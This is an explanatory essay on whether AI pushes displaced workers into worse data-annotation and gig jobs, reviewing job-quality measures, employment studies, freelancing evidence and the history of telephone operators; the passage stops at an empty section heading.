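# AI, job loss and job quality: whether automation pushes workers into worse work in data annotation and gig jobs

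## What the claim says and how job quality is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) does away with some paid work and creates other paid work. Part of the new work is data annotation: labelling, rating, writing or checking the data that companies use to train and test AI systems. Annotation overlaps with gig work, which online platforms hand out task by task, usually to people they class as self-employed. Critics argue that automation pushes workers into these jobs and leaves them worse off, while technology companies collect the proceeds. Their argument is a chain of four links:

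1. AI removes work that people used to do for pay.
2. The people who lose that work move into annotation or gig jobs.
3. Those jobs are worse.
4. The gains go to others.

Fan Yang, a research fellow at Melbourne Law School, makes a recent version of the case in *An AI job boom?* (2026). Yang writes that a precarious job market is pushing more professionals into data labelling, and that the work AI leaves to people is often more mentally and emotionally demanding than the work it replaced. The evidence so far is ten interviews with workers in China and Australia, which show that such cases exist but not how common they are. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, from the Communications Workers of America, is a typical statement of the part of the claim about gains. The trade union and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers, interviewed 15, and contrasted their money troubles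 with the record profits of the big technology companies. Low wages alongside high profits are compatible with the claim but don't establish that the profits came out of the wages.

Each link in the claim can be true or false independently of the others. AI might eliminate many jobs whose former holders go into shops, offices or early retirement, in which case studying annotation would miss the harm. Or annotation might be bad work done mostly by people whom AI never displaced. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), which covers the better-paid end of AI training, lists professionals going through layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees adding a side gig after hours, and people with new advanced degrees facing a brutal job market. Only the professionals on that list have clearly lost a job, and layoffs have many causes besides AI. Darius Osborne, whose story opens the Reuters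 Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, finished a degree at Howard University, could not get an entry-level newsroom job, and found that the best job open to him was labelling data for Meta. He had not lost a newsroom job, so his case fits the claim only if AI had reduced the number of entry-level posts, which one person's career cannot show.

As a made-up example, suppose 1,000 people lose work to AI, 50 of them turn to annotation or gig jobs, and 40 of those 50 end up worse off. The claim describes those 40 people. The other 950 may have suffered as much or more, but in other ways, and a policy aimed at annotation would not reach them.

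### What annotators and gig workers do

Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2024), in *A typology of artificial intelligence data work*, define AI data work as the human labour that prepares datasets and evaluates model outputs. They exclude software engineers, as well as social media moderators whose decisions do not feed into an AI system. Their definition adds that companies often outsource the work to "low-paid and marginalised workers". That may well be true, but it is better left out of the definition because whether the jobs are bad is in dispute. Moderation and annotation are also hard to separate in practice. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) traces how outsourcing firms in Africa sell both to North American and European companies, so evidence about their staff often covers the two together.

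In one annotation task, a worker draws a rectangle around every car, cyclist and pedestrian in a photograph of a busy street and tags each one. If the client wants more precision, the annotator traces each object's outline with a many-sided shape or marks its exact edges. A quality analyst then looks for missed objects and wrong labels. Engineers feed the finished images into a model, which learns from them to recognise objects on the road. Muldoon and colleagues observed this sort of work in 2023 at the outsourcing firm Sama, in its centres in Nairobi, Kenya, and Gulu, Uganda. Every project at Sama had to reach at least 95% accuracy, some clients building self-driving vehicles wanted 98% or 99%, and clients could send back work that fell short. In his annotation job for Meta, Osborne instead reviews AI-generated videos and prompts and labels whether they meet quality standards.

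In a typical gig task, such as a meal delivery, the courier's phone shows a restaurant, an address and a fee. The courier accepts and delivers the food, and the app credits the fee but may not offer another delivery. Ride-hailing drivers, online freelancers and many annotators are also paid by the task, with no guarantee of more work. Someone who labels pictures through a platform is therefore both an annotator and a gig worker, while a staff member doing the same work at Sama is only an annotator.

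Outsourcing firms employ staff to do annotation, moderation or customer service for client companies. Their annotators are trained by the firm and work in an office under supervisors. Muldoon and colleagues found that a large share of Sama's workers had been there for at least three to five years. Because these annotators share a building, they can also organise and strike together. Platform annotators answer an open call from wherever they live. They have no employment contract, the client may refuse to pay for work it judges poor, and a task can pay as little as a few cents. Yang's interviewees were not formally contractors either, and the platforms called them "users".

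According to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), most data workers in poorer countries work through platforms, while companies, call centres and start-ups recruit a smaller number. Rich countries also have data workers. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, drawing on research by Claartje ter Hoeven of Utrecht University and her team, describes those in Europe as often highly educated people who want flexible hours. At the top of the market, the start-up Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day for training data, much of it from professionals teaching AI to do their own jobs, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

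Some arrangements fall between a staff job and platform work. Microsoft runs an internal platform for labelling data and finds the workers through outside vendors, so a person can work on its products for years without being its employee. Whether someone is self-employed is therefore often disputed. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, adopted a convention on platform work. According to Digital Watch's *ILO adopts historic rules for app-based workers*, it covers ride-hailing, delivery, online freelancing and data work. The convention applies to both employees and the self-employed. The ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* explains that the facts of the work, not the contract alone, should guide decisions about a worker's status.

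### Displacement and augmentation

Displacement is the loss of a job, or of paid tasks, because a machine or program now does the work. Augmentation is AI helping a worker without replacing them. In annotation, for example, outsourcing firms now use software that labels images automatically, and annotators correct the results. Sama advertises that its machine-assisted process is two to four times as efficient, and its competitor CloudFactory promises labels five times faster.

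For the individual annotator, this is augmentation. Its effect on annotators as a group depends on how much labelling clients want. If each person produces four times as much and orders stay the same, the firm needs a quarter of the hours, so one worker in four keeps their hours and three are displaced. If orders also grow fourfold, nobody loses hours. All ten of Yang's interviewees reported getting less work as AI advanced, and the remaining tasks were harder and slower.

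Opinion surveys cannot settle which of these is happening, because a worker can be right to worry about losing their job to AI and also right that AI has improved their performance and made work more enjoyable. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly high-income countries, reports on its *Job quality* page that 60% of workers worry about losing their job to AI. Among people in manufacturing and finance who work with AI, four in five say it improved their performance and three in five say they enjoy work more because of it.

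### The OECD's three dimensions

Job quality means how good a job is for the person doing it: pay, security, hours, health, control over the work, and prospects. Several organisations have tried to measure it in a way that allows comparison across countries. *Measuring and Assessing Job Quality* (Cazes, Hijzen and Saint-Martin, 2015) details the OECD's framework, which has three dimensions: earnings, labour market security and the working environment. The framework includes these because research ties them to workers' well-being, and leaves out job satisfaction because it depends too much on individual tastes.

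**Earnings.** The basic measure is the gross hourly wage, adjusted for what money buys in each country. Because well-being depends on how wages are spread as well as on their average, the OECD combines the two in a "generalised mean". It raises every wage to a power *a*, averages the results, then raises that average to the power 1/*a*. When *a* is 1, this is the ordinary average, and lower values give more weight to badly paid workers. For two workers earning $10 and $30 an hour, the ordinary average is $20, while the generalised mean is $15 when *a* is −1 and about $12.40 when *a* is −3. The formula describes a group or a country, so for a single annotator the useful figure is the hourly wage. Surveys of employees count paid hours, but platform workers also search, wait and take tests unpaid. A fair figure for them is effective hourly pay, which is earnings divided by all the time worked.

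The OECD measures **labour market security** by the share of earnings a worker can expect to lose through unemployment. It multiplies the monthly chance of becoming unemployed by the number of months a spell lasts, then subtracts the part of the loss that benefits cover. If the chance is 1% a month and a spell lasts eight months, the worker can expect to be unemployed 8% of the time. If half of unemployed people get benefits, and benefits replace 60% of pay, insurance covers 30% of the loss and 5.6% of earnings remain at risk. The method doesn't work in countries with little or no unemployment insurance, because people who cannot afford to be unemployed take any work they can get. For those countries, the OECD adds the risk of falling into extreme low pay, which it sets at $1 an hour after tax, adjusted for local prices. The calculation also assumes that people move only between employment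 and unemployment, so it doesn't account for an annotator whose account is open but has no tasks.

**Working environment.** The OECD uses survey questions to measure "job strain", which means having more demands than resources to meet them. Questions about demands ask about time pressure (working more than 50 hours a week, working at very high speed to tight deadlines, finding it hard to take an hour or two off) and physical risk (painful positions, heavy loads, vibration, noise, heat or cold). Questions about resources ask whether workers can choose the order or method of their tasks, whether they learn new things or receive training, and whether they feel at home at work and have very good friends there. A job counts as strained if it has one type of demand and no resources, or both types of demand and at most one type of resource. An annotator working to tight deadlines, with no training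 and no say over the method, would therefore count as strained if they worked alone, but not if they worked in an office full of friends.

Cazes and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their approach. Their strain figures come from two surveys from 2005. Researchers still dispute whether the model suits the self-employed, since people who set their own hours may choose long ones, and some suggest that bargaining power is a better measure of that group's resources than autonomy. It is also hard to tell from survey data whether people really run their own business or depend on one client, which is the main question about many platform workers. The list does not cover exposure to disturbing images or text. The OECD has since published guidelines that divide the working environment more finely, into 6 dimensions and 17 characteristics, with model questions that national surveys could adopt.

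The OECD also does not combine the three dimensions into one score, because people in different places would weigh pay against conditions differently. So its measures don't settle whether a move that raises pay but reduces security is an improvement overall.

### Worse than what?

Even on one dimension, "worse" needs something to compare with. The obvious choice is the worker's previous job. Downgrading is defined this way: it means moving after job loss to an occupation that pays less or uses fewer of the worker's skills. This comparison doesn't work for people like Osborne, who had no previous job in their field. Another choice is the outside option, the best job or income the worker could have instead. The third is a fixed standard that is the same for every worker in a place, such as a living wage, which covers a household's basic costs where it lives. The OECD's extreme low-pay line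 is also a fixed standard, though a far lower one. Cazes and colleagues preferred it to a fraction of the median wage because the typical worker in one country may be much poorer than the typical worker in another.

Yang's essay draws on all three. Yang argues that the remaining work is harder than what it replaced, that the job is often a last resort, for disabled workers among others, and that the pay does not cover daily expenses. The complaint about a last resort is also a reason not to remove the job, because taking away the only job a person can get leaves that person with less, however poor the job. *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025), an eight-month ethnography with 34 Bangladeshi platform workers and others connected to the work, found that people in low-income communities with little schooling often regard platform work as a prestigious technology job. The study also records unfair pay, which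 is compatible with the prestige because people are comparing platform work with their neighbours' jobs.

In an invented example, Amina earned $600 a month in a call centre until a chatbot took over the calls. She now labels images through a platform for $400 a month. Her only alternative is a market stall that would bring in $250, and a living wage in her city is $450. Her annotation job pays $200 a month less than her old one, $150 more than the stall, and $50 less than a living wage. The $200 gap measures what automation cost her. Someone deciding whether to shut the platform down needs the $150 figure, and someone setting a minimum rate needs the $50 figure.

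If Amina worked 160 hours a month at the call centre and now spends 160 paid hours plus 40 unpaid hours waiting on the platform, her monthly income has fallen by a third, but her effective hourly pay has fallen by nearly half, from $3.75 to $2.00. She has also exchanged an employment contract for an account that the platform can close.

The outside option can also change, and AI may be the cause. Suppose chatbots displace more of the city's call-centre staff, some of them open stalls, and the income from a stall drops to $150 a month. Annotation now pays Amina $250 a month more than her alternative, up from $150, even though her pay has not risen.

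## How much work AI has displaced so far

Company announcements are a poor guide to how many jobs AI has displaced. Brookings points out in a review of the research that blaming AI for layoffs makes a chief executive look better than admitting to over-hiring after the pandemic. Economists therefore mostly use employment records to look for job losses in occupations with high exposure to AI. An occupation has high exposure if AI could do much of its work, or if people already use AI for much of it, whether or not any jobs have been lost.

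### How exposure studies work

Many of these studies begin with O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. The researchers, or an AI model they prompt, judge whether a chatbot could save a worker a lot of time on each task. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that qualify. The researchers then rank occupations by score, split them into groups (often fifths), and compare how employment in each group has changed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

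Suppose a region has 1,000 bookkeepers, who score high on AI exposure, and 1,000 roofers, who score low. Three years later it has 1,020 bookkeepers and 1,080 roofers. The number of bookkeepers has grown, but an exposure study would record a shortfall of six percentage points relative to roofers. Attributing that shortfall to AI assumes that the two occupations would have grown at the same rate without it, and much of the argument over these studies is about that assumption.

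There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the fall in hiring in the occupations most exposed to it. US interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, and many of them suit remote work, which may make firms less willing to hire beginners. One of the papers that Brookings reviews found that job postings in exposed occupations were already falling in 2022 before ChatGPT's release. Exposure rankings also disagree with each other, and several clerical occupations score high on what AI could do but low on how much people use it.

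*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) finds that ChatGPT had almost no effect on unemployment in the more exposed half of US occupations. The paper compares each exposed occupation with a weighted blend of less exposed ones that had followed the same path before 2022. By the same method, weekly earnings in the exposed occupations were $89 higher, in 2010 prices. A plain before-and-after comparison of the two halves suggested that ChatGPT had raised unemployment in the more exposed half by 1.2 percentage points, but unemployment in the two halves had already been moving differently for years.

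Fewer than a fifth of US firms were using AI in any capacity when Brookings reviewed the research. A technology that so few firms have adopted cannot yet have displaced many people, so job losses to date may understate its later effects.

### The gap among young workers

The best-known evidence of decline comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for US employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15% in the data through July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and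 total employment at these firms rose by about 6%.

The 19% is a shortfall relative to other young workers, and the actual fall in jobs was 11%. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers in exposed occupations, not because they dismissed more. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in those occupations as elsewhere. Most of the shortfall is therefore jobs that young people never got, like the newsroom job that Darius Osborne could not find.

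Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the effect of AI, and they tested several other explanations. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths at about 18 percentage points. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves it to 9. It's hard to know which figure to prefer. If the job market for graduates has weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, the smaller figure is better. But chatbots are good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so AI may be hurting graduates in particular, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

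During the pandemic, before ChatGPT's release, exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to other occupations. They have since lost about 30, which reversed that gain and left young workers about 17 points below their relative position in 2018 and 2019.

The size of the gap also depends on the data source. Over 2022 to 2024, the most exposed fifth fell 13 points behind the least exposed in the ADP data, but only 2 points behind in the Census Bureau's national survey, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services but differ for education, health and public administration, possibly in part because the Bureau changed how it weights its survey. The 19% therefore applies to the firms in the ADP sample, which are larger than average, and the national figure is probably smaller.

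Government employment records show a similar pattern, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of ADP's clients. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used US records that match employees to employers and compared more and less exposed industries within states. Over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of industries fell by 12.4%, mainly because hiring dropped. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the decline to interest-rate policy, which would leave at least nine percentage points to explain. Some of the trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. Hiring also dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release. That timing fits the AI explanation, but it is very soon for firms to have reorganised their work around a new tool.

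### Studies that find no effect

In 2025, researchers from the Budget Lab at Yale University and Brookings looked for displacement across the whole US labour market. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had barely changed, and the share of unemployed people coming from exposed jobs had not risen. The researchers conceded that their method could miss displacement that was small or just beginning.

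Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. An 11% fall in employment among that 57% lowers total employment by at most about 0.6%, so employment could have fallen among exposed young workers with little change in the total.

A Danish study is a more direct challenge because it has data on which workplaces adopted AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, across 11 highly exposed occupations including office clerks, customer support specialists and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar people who did not use chatbots, before and after the chatbots arrived. Two years after the arrival, they could rule out an average effect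 on earnings or hours larger than 2%. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark as well, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut back on them more than other workplaces.

If AI were behind the fall, one would expect adopters to lead it. But the comparison workplaces were not free of AI, since about 40% of workers had used chatbots on the job even where the employer did nothing to promote them. Firms that have not adopted AI may also stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to improve or because their customers now do the work themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list such problems with studies that compare adopters and non-adopters. The Danish records also stop in December 2024, and chatbots are only one way to use AI. Brookings reports that 77% of the tasks firms ran through the programming interface of Anthropic's AI model Claude were for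 automation, while about half of chatbot use was for helping a person do the work.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work*, published in November 2026, finds no overall decline in US payrolls up to the first quarter of 2026, and no decline linked to an industry's exposure to AI. According to the paper, payroll totals would look the same if AI had no effect or if it were only spreading slowly, and any difference should appear first within occupations and in the hiring of newcomers, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found one.

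Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* describes a study by Johnston and Makridis that found output and employment grew more where exposure to AI was higher. The study compared each local industry with the same industry in other states, where exposure can differ. For example, a Texan oil firm may employ more coders and marketers than one in Oklahoma. The data run only through 2024, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), and a sector can grow while hiring fewer beginners.

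Headcounts also don't capture changes inside a job. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used an AI model to extract the tasks from 9.4 million US job postings and mark those that generative AI could speed up. From late 2023, the average posting contained less of this work. Employers advertising fewer of the jobs exposed to AI accounted for 52% of the decline, and employers rewriting the tasks in jobs they kept advertising accounted for 39%. A clerk whose employer removes the drafting and adds more phone calls may have lost paid tasks to AI but still counts as employed.

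### How much displacement the null results allow

A null result, or a finding of no clear effect, is informative only if the study could have detected an effect of a plausible size. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) tests whether the data in the Budget Lab's comparison exclude "full conversion", the extreme case in which employers turned all the time that AI saved into lower employment.

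1. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed US adults spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their work hours using generative AI and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Over the dates in the comparison, an hour with AI saved about 0.36 of an hour, or 22 minutes.
2. They write the effect on jobs as: change in log employment = −*q* × share of work time done with AI. For small changes, the log change is close to the percentage change. Under full conversion *q* is 0.36, so an occupation that does 10% of its work with AI loses about 3.6% of its employment.
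3. They divide the AI time among occupations in proportion to an index of how much people use AI for each occupation's tasks. On their figures, the more exposed group did just under 13 percentage points more of its work with AI than the comparison group. Full conversion would then leave its employment about 4.6% lower than otherwise.
4. They re-estimate the employment gap from the Current Population Survey, the monthly US household survey, for early 2022 to early 2026. The exposed group did about 1.3% better than the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.0% worse to 7.6% better.
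5. They convert the worst end of the interval back into *q*. Dividing 5.0 by just under 13 gives 0.39, the largest response that the data allow.

The null result cannot rule out full conversion, because 0.39 is above 0.36. The central estimate is a small gain in jobs, so this isn't evidence that full conversion happened. The gap is also small. A version that removes earlier trends gives 0.38, and it seemed to rule out full conversion until Meng and Chen raised the number of random resamples behind the interval from 499 to almost two million. A second comparison, based on work by Chandar, gives 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35.

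The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- AI time rises in proportion to the index of use.
- An hour of AI work has the same effect on employment in every occupation.
- The people who reported their AI hours resemble the people in the employment survey.
- The mix of occupations inside each group stays as it was in 2022.
- Displaced workers do not move into the comparison group. If they do, the measured gap overstates the loss.
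- Without AI, any other trends in employment would have had nothing to do with exposure.

The weakest assumption seems to be that AI use rises in proportion to the exposure index. Across 22 broad occupational groups, AI hours rose with the index only about a quarter as steeply as Meng and Chen assume. If the same holds for individual occupations, exposed and unexposed workers differ less in their actual use of AI than the paper assumes, and the null result rules out even less. Meng and Chen also made several choices after seeing the results.

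Even if employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, the loss would be modest, at 1.4% to 2.2% of work hours, or around one job in fifty. Some evidence suggests that employers use the time differently, as 85% of the Danish chatbot users said they spent it on other tasks. But that figure covers only people who kept their jobs, not those whom employers would otherwise have hired.

### Online freelancing

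The payroll studies leave out self-employed people, whose work one would expect AI to displace first. A client on a freelance platform who needs less writing can post fewer tasks, and the freelancer loses paid work without being dismissed, whereas an employer has to decide what to do with a writer on staff.

Wang and colleagues report that studies, including those by Hui, Demirci, Teutloff and their co-authors, generally find that generative AI has reduced demand or earnings in online freelance work that is easy to automate, such as writing and translation. At the time these effects appeared, most studies of ordinary employment still found none. The freelance studies cover particular kinds of task on particular platforms, so they are a poor basis for estimating job losses among employees. They also complicate the claim that AI pushes people into gig work, because gig work is among the first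 kinds of work to shrink.

Losses in one kind of task can also spread to others. *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (Latif, 2026) cites research in which many freelancers who had worked with text began bidding for programming tasks because ChatGPT had made coding easier for them. That helps these freelancers but gives programmers more competition.

Latif's study concerns Kenya, where freelancers have won work from abroad by charging less than people in richer countries. Cheap AI threatens that advantage. Latif scored tasks in writing, virtual assistance, transcription, and web and software development for disruption (how far AI changes the way people do the work) and vulnerability (how far that change threatens their income). Disruption was high in all four fields. Vulnerability was lower and varied between them, partly because AI also speeds up the unpaid tasks that take up much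 of a freelancer's time.

A hypothetical example shows that offset and its limit. A transcriber earns $120 a week for 30 paid hours and spends another 10 unpaid hours looking for work, so her effective hourly pay is $3.00. AI halves the unpaid time, but competition cuts her rates by 10%. She now earns $108 for 35 hours, or about $3.09 an hour. Her weekly income is lower than before unless she can fill enough of the five spare hours with paid work.

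Latif compared the scores with a survey of 52 freelancers in Nairobi and 20 follow-up interviews. The freelancers reported that AI had changed how they did their tasks and that competition was increasing. How worried they were about losing work depended on whether they had adapted their skills and found good uses for AI. The sample is small and comes from one city, and surveys of working freelancers tend to miss those who have already given up. The scores are projections and do not measure lost income.

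### Who is hit

The evidence that AI has displaced workers is strongest for young people starting office careers, but young workers usually suffer when hiring slows. Meng and Chen note that young workers in the same kinds of job also fell behind during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI-exposed workers up to the age of 30 had fallen behind, a wider age range than in occupations with more graduates. Experience may protect people less in those jobs.

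Many of the AI-exposed jobs that don't require a degree are clerical, such as bank teller, file clerk, bookkeeper and receptionist. Women hold more exposed jobs than men at every age, and employment in the ADP data fell more steeply for young women than for young men. But clerical work's share of employment was falling as computers spread, long before chatbots, so a decline now may partly continue that trend. AI also helps some people enter clerical work. Danish chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, most often into clerical or IT support jobs, which require no formal credentials.

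Wang and colleagues find that exposure to AI is highest in finance, professional services and information, and lowest in hotels and restaurants, shops, and transport and warehousing, so low-paid workers as a whole are not the most exposed. Low-paid workers who do lose work to AI are more likely to be clerks or online freelancers. In the ADP data, base pay has hardly moved with exposure, so employees have mostly faced fewer openings rather than lower pay. Freelancers can get both fewer tasks and less pay for each, and Latif points out that they have no employment safety net when that happens.

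## What happens to displaced workers, and how many reach gig or annotation work

People who lose a job usually earn less for years afterwards, whatever the reason they lost it. Scholars Strategy Network's *The Human Downsides of Job Loss in Good Times and Bad* reports that their earnings initially fall by 30% or more, and are 9% to 12% lower in the long term, compared with similar people who kept their jobs. These figures are for workers with fairly short service who lost their jobs outside mass layoffs, so the losses aren't limited to closures of big factories.

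Most of the cost of job loss comes from difficulty finding another full-time job, according to *Employment, hours, and earnings consequences of job loss*, which uses US surveys of displaced workers from 1984 to 2016. People who went from one full-time job to another lost fairly little in weekly earnings on average, and a substantial minority earned more than before. This matters for annotation and gig work, where hours are uncertain. Someone who replaces a full-time job with 15 hours a week of labelling loses most of their income even if the hourly rate is the same.

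### How much of the loss comes from technology

Losing a job to technology seems to be somewhat worse than losing one for other reasons. A Goldman Sachs study, summarised in the CHRO Association's *When tech replaces jobs the fallout can lasts years*, followed more than 20,000 US workers over four decades. People who lost jobs in shrinking, routine-heavy occupations took longer to find work than those who lost jobs in steadier or growing ones, and their pay fell by over 3% more when they were re-employed. Their earnings also grew more slowly over the next decade than those of people who had never lost a job, but that comparison cannot separate the effect of technology from the effect of losing any job.

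Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, find that technological change accounts for much more of the fall in earnings after job loss, at 45%. They estimated how much technology had changed each occupation from the skill requirements in nearly all online job vacancies. They argue that new jobs in a displaced worker's old occupation require new skills, and that workers who lack those skills downgrade to occupations that still use their old ones but pay less. In an interview about the paper, *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, they trace the result to workers who switched out of the occupations most exposed to technological change.

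The 45% is a share of the earnings lost by people who lost jobs for any reason, not the share of displaced workers who lost their jobs to machines. Suppose a bookkeeper's employer goes bankrupt and she earns $10,000 a year less afterwards. By Braxton and Taska's average, $4,500 of that loss is because bookkeeping vacancies now require skills she doesn't have, even though her employer automated nothing. AI could therefore increase how much workers' earnings fall after job loss without causing many job losses itself. The paper came out in early 2023, so its estimate reflects older technology, and chatbots may change skill requirements faster or slower.

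How well displaced workers' earnings recover depends heavily on whether they move to more or less demanding work. A study by Neffke and co-authors, cited in Manning and Aguirre's *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026), found that displaced workers who moved to jobs demanding more skill caught up within seven years with what they would have earned otherwise, while those who moved to less demanding occupations never did. Older workers also do worse. In one US study, displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44.

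The evidence is mixed on whether education protects displaced workers from wage losses. One study in the review found that wages fell by 20% after displacement for graduates but only 3% for people who had not finished high school, because graduates had more training that was specific to their old firm. Another found smaller losses among the better educated. This disagreement matters because many of the jobs most exposed to AI are graduate jobs.

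### What happened to telephone operators

Generative AI is too recent for anyone to have followed displaced workers for a decade. The closest thing to a long-run test is the automation of telephone operators' work. In the early 1900s, operators connected each call by hand at a switchboard, and the job was one of the most common for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, moved more than half the national network to dial telephones, which let customers place their own calls. It switched city by city, and the timing depended more on the size of the local network than on the local job market. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, didn't switch until 1939.

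In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used the timing of each city's switch to dial telephones to compare cities of similar size. After a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50% to 80%. The cuts eliminated nearly 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, who made up almost all operators. Because turnover was high, the loss closed off an entry-level job to a larger share of people, perhaps 10% to 15% of some age groups.

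To see what happened to women who were already operators, Feigenbaum and Gross linked census records to family trees on a genealogy website, so that they could follow women who changed their names on marriage. They matched each operator with similar working women from the same neighbourhood, and looked at both ten years later:

- Operators in cities that had gone over to dial were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators still, which removes about a third of those who would have stayed in the job.
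- Operators who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. The effect on the employment of younger ones was smaller and less certain.
- Among those still working, operators in dial cities were 11 points more likely to have changed occupation or industry, and their occupations ranked about 5% lower in pay than they would have otherwise.

The last figure uses women's typical earnings in each occupation in 1940, because earlier censuses did not collect income data. If an operator became a typist and earned less than other typists, the figure leaves out her extra loss. The averages are also fairly small because only about 40% of the women in the comparison were working a decade later. The loss was larger than average for a woman who had meant to make a career of the job.

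A 1933 US government report followed up 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities a year after the switch. The telephone company had taken back 18 of them, some at exchanges in other cities. Another 33 had found work in other industries: 10 in shops, 8 in clerical jobs, 7 on the private switchboards of other businesses, 4 in factories, and the rest in jobs such as waitressing, nursing and beauty work. The other 27 were in neither group. Many of those who found work had been unemployed first and earned less afterwards.

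Young women who came of age after the switch fared much better. They were as likely to work as earlier generations, because secretarial and restaurant jobs grew enough to replace the lost operator jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross find no sign that wages fell as a result, though wage data for the period are thin. Most of the extra secretarial jobs appeared in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Secretarial and restaurant work replaced fewer of the lost jobs in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

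This history supports part of the claim about displaced workers, since some incumbents ended up in worse-paid work and no new generation of jobs made up for it. But later cohorts recovered, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that today's shortfall among young workers is permanent. Dial switching also shut newcomers out of operating, and they found other jobs, including secretarial work that paid about as well and restaurant work that paid less. Whether today's graduates can do the same depends on which other jobs grow. The would-be operators had an advantage because dial switching eliminated only one occupation and did not replace typists, whereas chatbots can do parts of many office jobs at once. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that their case affected a much smaller share of employment than AI might.

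### Where workers in declining occupations go

Song, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, studied US occupations in which AI could affect more than half of the tasks. They used the government's ten-year employment projections to sort these occupations into growing (such as data scientists), stable, and declining (such as data entry keyers and telemarketers). They then used a national household survey to identify workers who changed occupation from one year to the next between 2018 and 2024. According to the abstract, workers in declining occupations were 5.2 times more likely to move to another declining occupation than to a growing one.

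That figure needs unpacking, because it is a ratio of odds and sounds larger than the pattern behind it:

1. The yardstick is people who left a stable occupation.
2. Compared with them, people who left a declining occupation had 2.44 times the odds of entering a declining occupation instead of a stable one.
3. They had 0.47 times the odds of entering a growing occupation instead of a stable one.
4. Dividing 2.44 by 0.47 gives 5.2.

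The model behind these odds also adjusts for workers' characteristics and the number of jobs each occupation offers. The unadjusted shares are less dramatic. Among people who left a declining occupation for a different one, 38% went to another declining occupation, about 34% to a stable one and about 28% to a growing one.

The finding that nearly 70% moved down or sideways covers only workers who went from one declining occupation to another. Song and colleagues count a move as upward if the new occupation's median pay is at least 5% higher than the old one's, and their estimates are for a white worker aged 35 to 56 with a high school education. Among such workers who moved between declining occupations, 30% moved up. Among all who left declining occupations, about 41% did, compared with 34% of those leaving stable occupations and 31% of those leaving growing ones. People leaving declining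 occupations probably moved up more often because many of those occupations pay little to begin with and most alternatives pay more.

Workers who went from a declining to a growing occupation had a 43% chance of moving up, against 30% for those who went to another declining occupation. That makes it reasonable to call declining occupations a trap, though some workers get out. But the data include people who changed jobs by choice, and leave out those who lost a job and had not yet found another. Workers in declining occupations were also no more likely to change occupation than those in stable ones, at 10.1% a year for both. And the projections reflect every reason an occupation might shrink, so the study describes workers in AI-exposed declining jobs without showing that AI caused the decline.

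Online career profiles suggest less disruption among better-paid workers. *Are workers changing their career strategy because of AI?* (Magrini, 2026) compared the next jobs of US software engineers, translators and search-engine specialists in 2023–2026 with those in 2019–2022. The most common next job was still in the same occupation, for half of the software engineers, 22% of the translators and 15% of the search specialists. Those shares were steady or slightly higher than in the earlier period. Fewer engineers moved into management (6%, down from 8%) and more called themselves founders (3%, up from 2%).

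Magrini sees the founders as people taking charge of their careers, but some may instead be laid-off workers who put a company name on their freelance work, and a profile doesn't show which. The comparison also covers only people who list a next job, so it omits those who didn't find one.

### Who is well placed to adapt

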